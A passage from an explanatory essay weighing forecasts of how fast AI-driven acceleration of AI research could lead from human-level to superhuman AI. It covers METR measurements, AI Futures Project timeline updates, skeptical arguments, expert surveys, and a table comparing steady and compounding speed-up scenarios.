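
Anthropic has run into another bottleneck, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This gives some support to the view that the interval would be short, but it covers only a year, and the analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts Anthropic removed.

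### Forecasts after the measurements

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on projects lasting months "in under a decade". In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Clark's prediction that, by the end of 2028, an AI would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself completely autonomously.

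The AI Futures Project, whose estimate of an 18-month takeoff appeared earlier, changed its forecast because of METR's assessment. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define a superhuman AI researcher roughly as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

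They calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, then projected this forward in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to pick good experiments, gave July or September 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman researcher. Extending what staff say about their own productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

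The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these methods depend on the same few months of data from one company. The full model had also just failed badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Keeping the cases that match the new number is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model is right. Lifland and colleagues were open about this. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, before they had settled on an explanation for the error.

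Their forecast implies that less than a year would separate an AI that can replace the best AI researchers from one that beats top experts at nearly everything, if both arrive in 2027. The first AI might still be worse than an ordinary person at some kinds of office work, so human-level AI in the strict sense could arrive between the two, only months before superhuman AI.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects slower progress. In a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argued that research needs computers and data as well as thought, so automating the thought alone won't cause runaway progress.

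The essay is mainly about when AI will arrive, but Erdil's reason for expecting it late is also a reason to expect a long interval between human-level and superhuman AI. A shortage of computers for experiments would slow down a superhuman researcher as well as a human one. METR's result counts somewhat against him, since progress in Anthropic's models sped up without faster growth in training computation. He could still be right, because AI may speed up research severalfold and then reach the limit he describes. The AI Futures Project and Erdil mainly disagree about how far away that limit is.

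In surveys, AI researchers have usually expected a slower transition than the AI Futures Project forecasts. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of superhuman machines within two years of human-level AI, the same as in Müller and Bostrom's earlier polls. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median chance of superhuman machines within thirty years of human-level AI was 60 percent, lower than in Müller and Bostrom's polls, and the median respondent thought an argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. All the respondents answered before anyone had measured AI speeding up AI research, so the surveys are more useful as a record of what experts expected then than as a forecast.

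### A soft or a hard takeoff?

In a soft takeoff, we would expect the speed-up to rise over several years, with each new model somewhat better than the last and people able to study each one. This fairly describes 2024 to 2026. Vinge's hard takeoff has no obvious precursors, so a laboratory might measure hardly any speed-up until the final week. A measured doubling of the pace of research, a year or more before anyone expects superhuman AI, is an obvious precursor and so doesn't fit Vinge's description.

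This counts against Vinge's version but not against a transition that takes a few months. A transition that fast depends on whether the speed-up itself keeps growing. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. The table extends these figures in two ways. In the first, the speed-up rises by 0.5 every six months. In the second, the part above 1, which is AI's contribution, grows 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7.

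| Date | Steady rise | Compounding rise |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| November 2026 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| May 2027 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| November 2027 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| May 2028 | 3.2 | 31 |

Both columns fit the existing data perfectly, but there are only two data points, and almost any curve would fit them. The steady rise would lead to a soft takeoff. If the rise compounds, by May 2028 a year of progress at the old rate would take about 12 days, and the transition could be over within months. Even that is slower than a hard takeoff in Vinge's sense, since AI would have to speed up progress about 88 times to fit just one year of the old progress into 100 hours.

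Anthropic's scenarios cover the same range. Progress may level off, it may compound while people continue to set the direction, or AI may take over the whole process and leave computing power as the main limit. Favaro and Clark thought the evidence pointed to the second scenario. They had not yet seen any of their curves begin to flatten, but that doesn't rule out the kind of S-curve Hofstadter suggested.

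Another measurement in May 2027 might not distinguish the two curves. METR's plausible range around its estimate of 2 ran from 1.3 to 3, and errors of that size could easily hide the difference between 2.2 and 3.5. By November 2027 the difference between 2.7 and 9.6 should be clear, if the tests still work. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher by about then, so the first data that could clearly distinguish the curves may arrive after the transition has begun.
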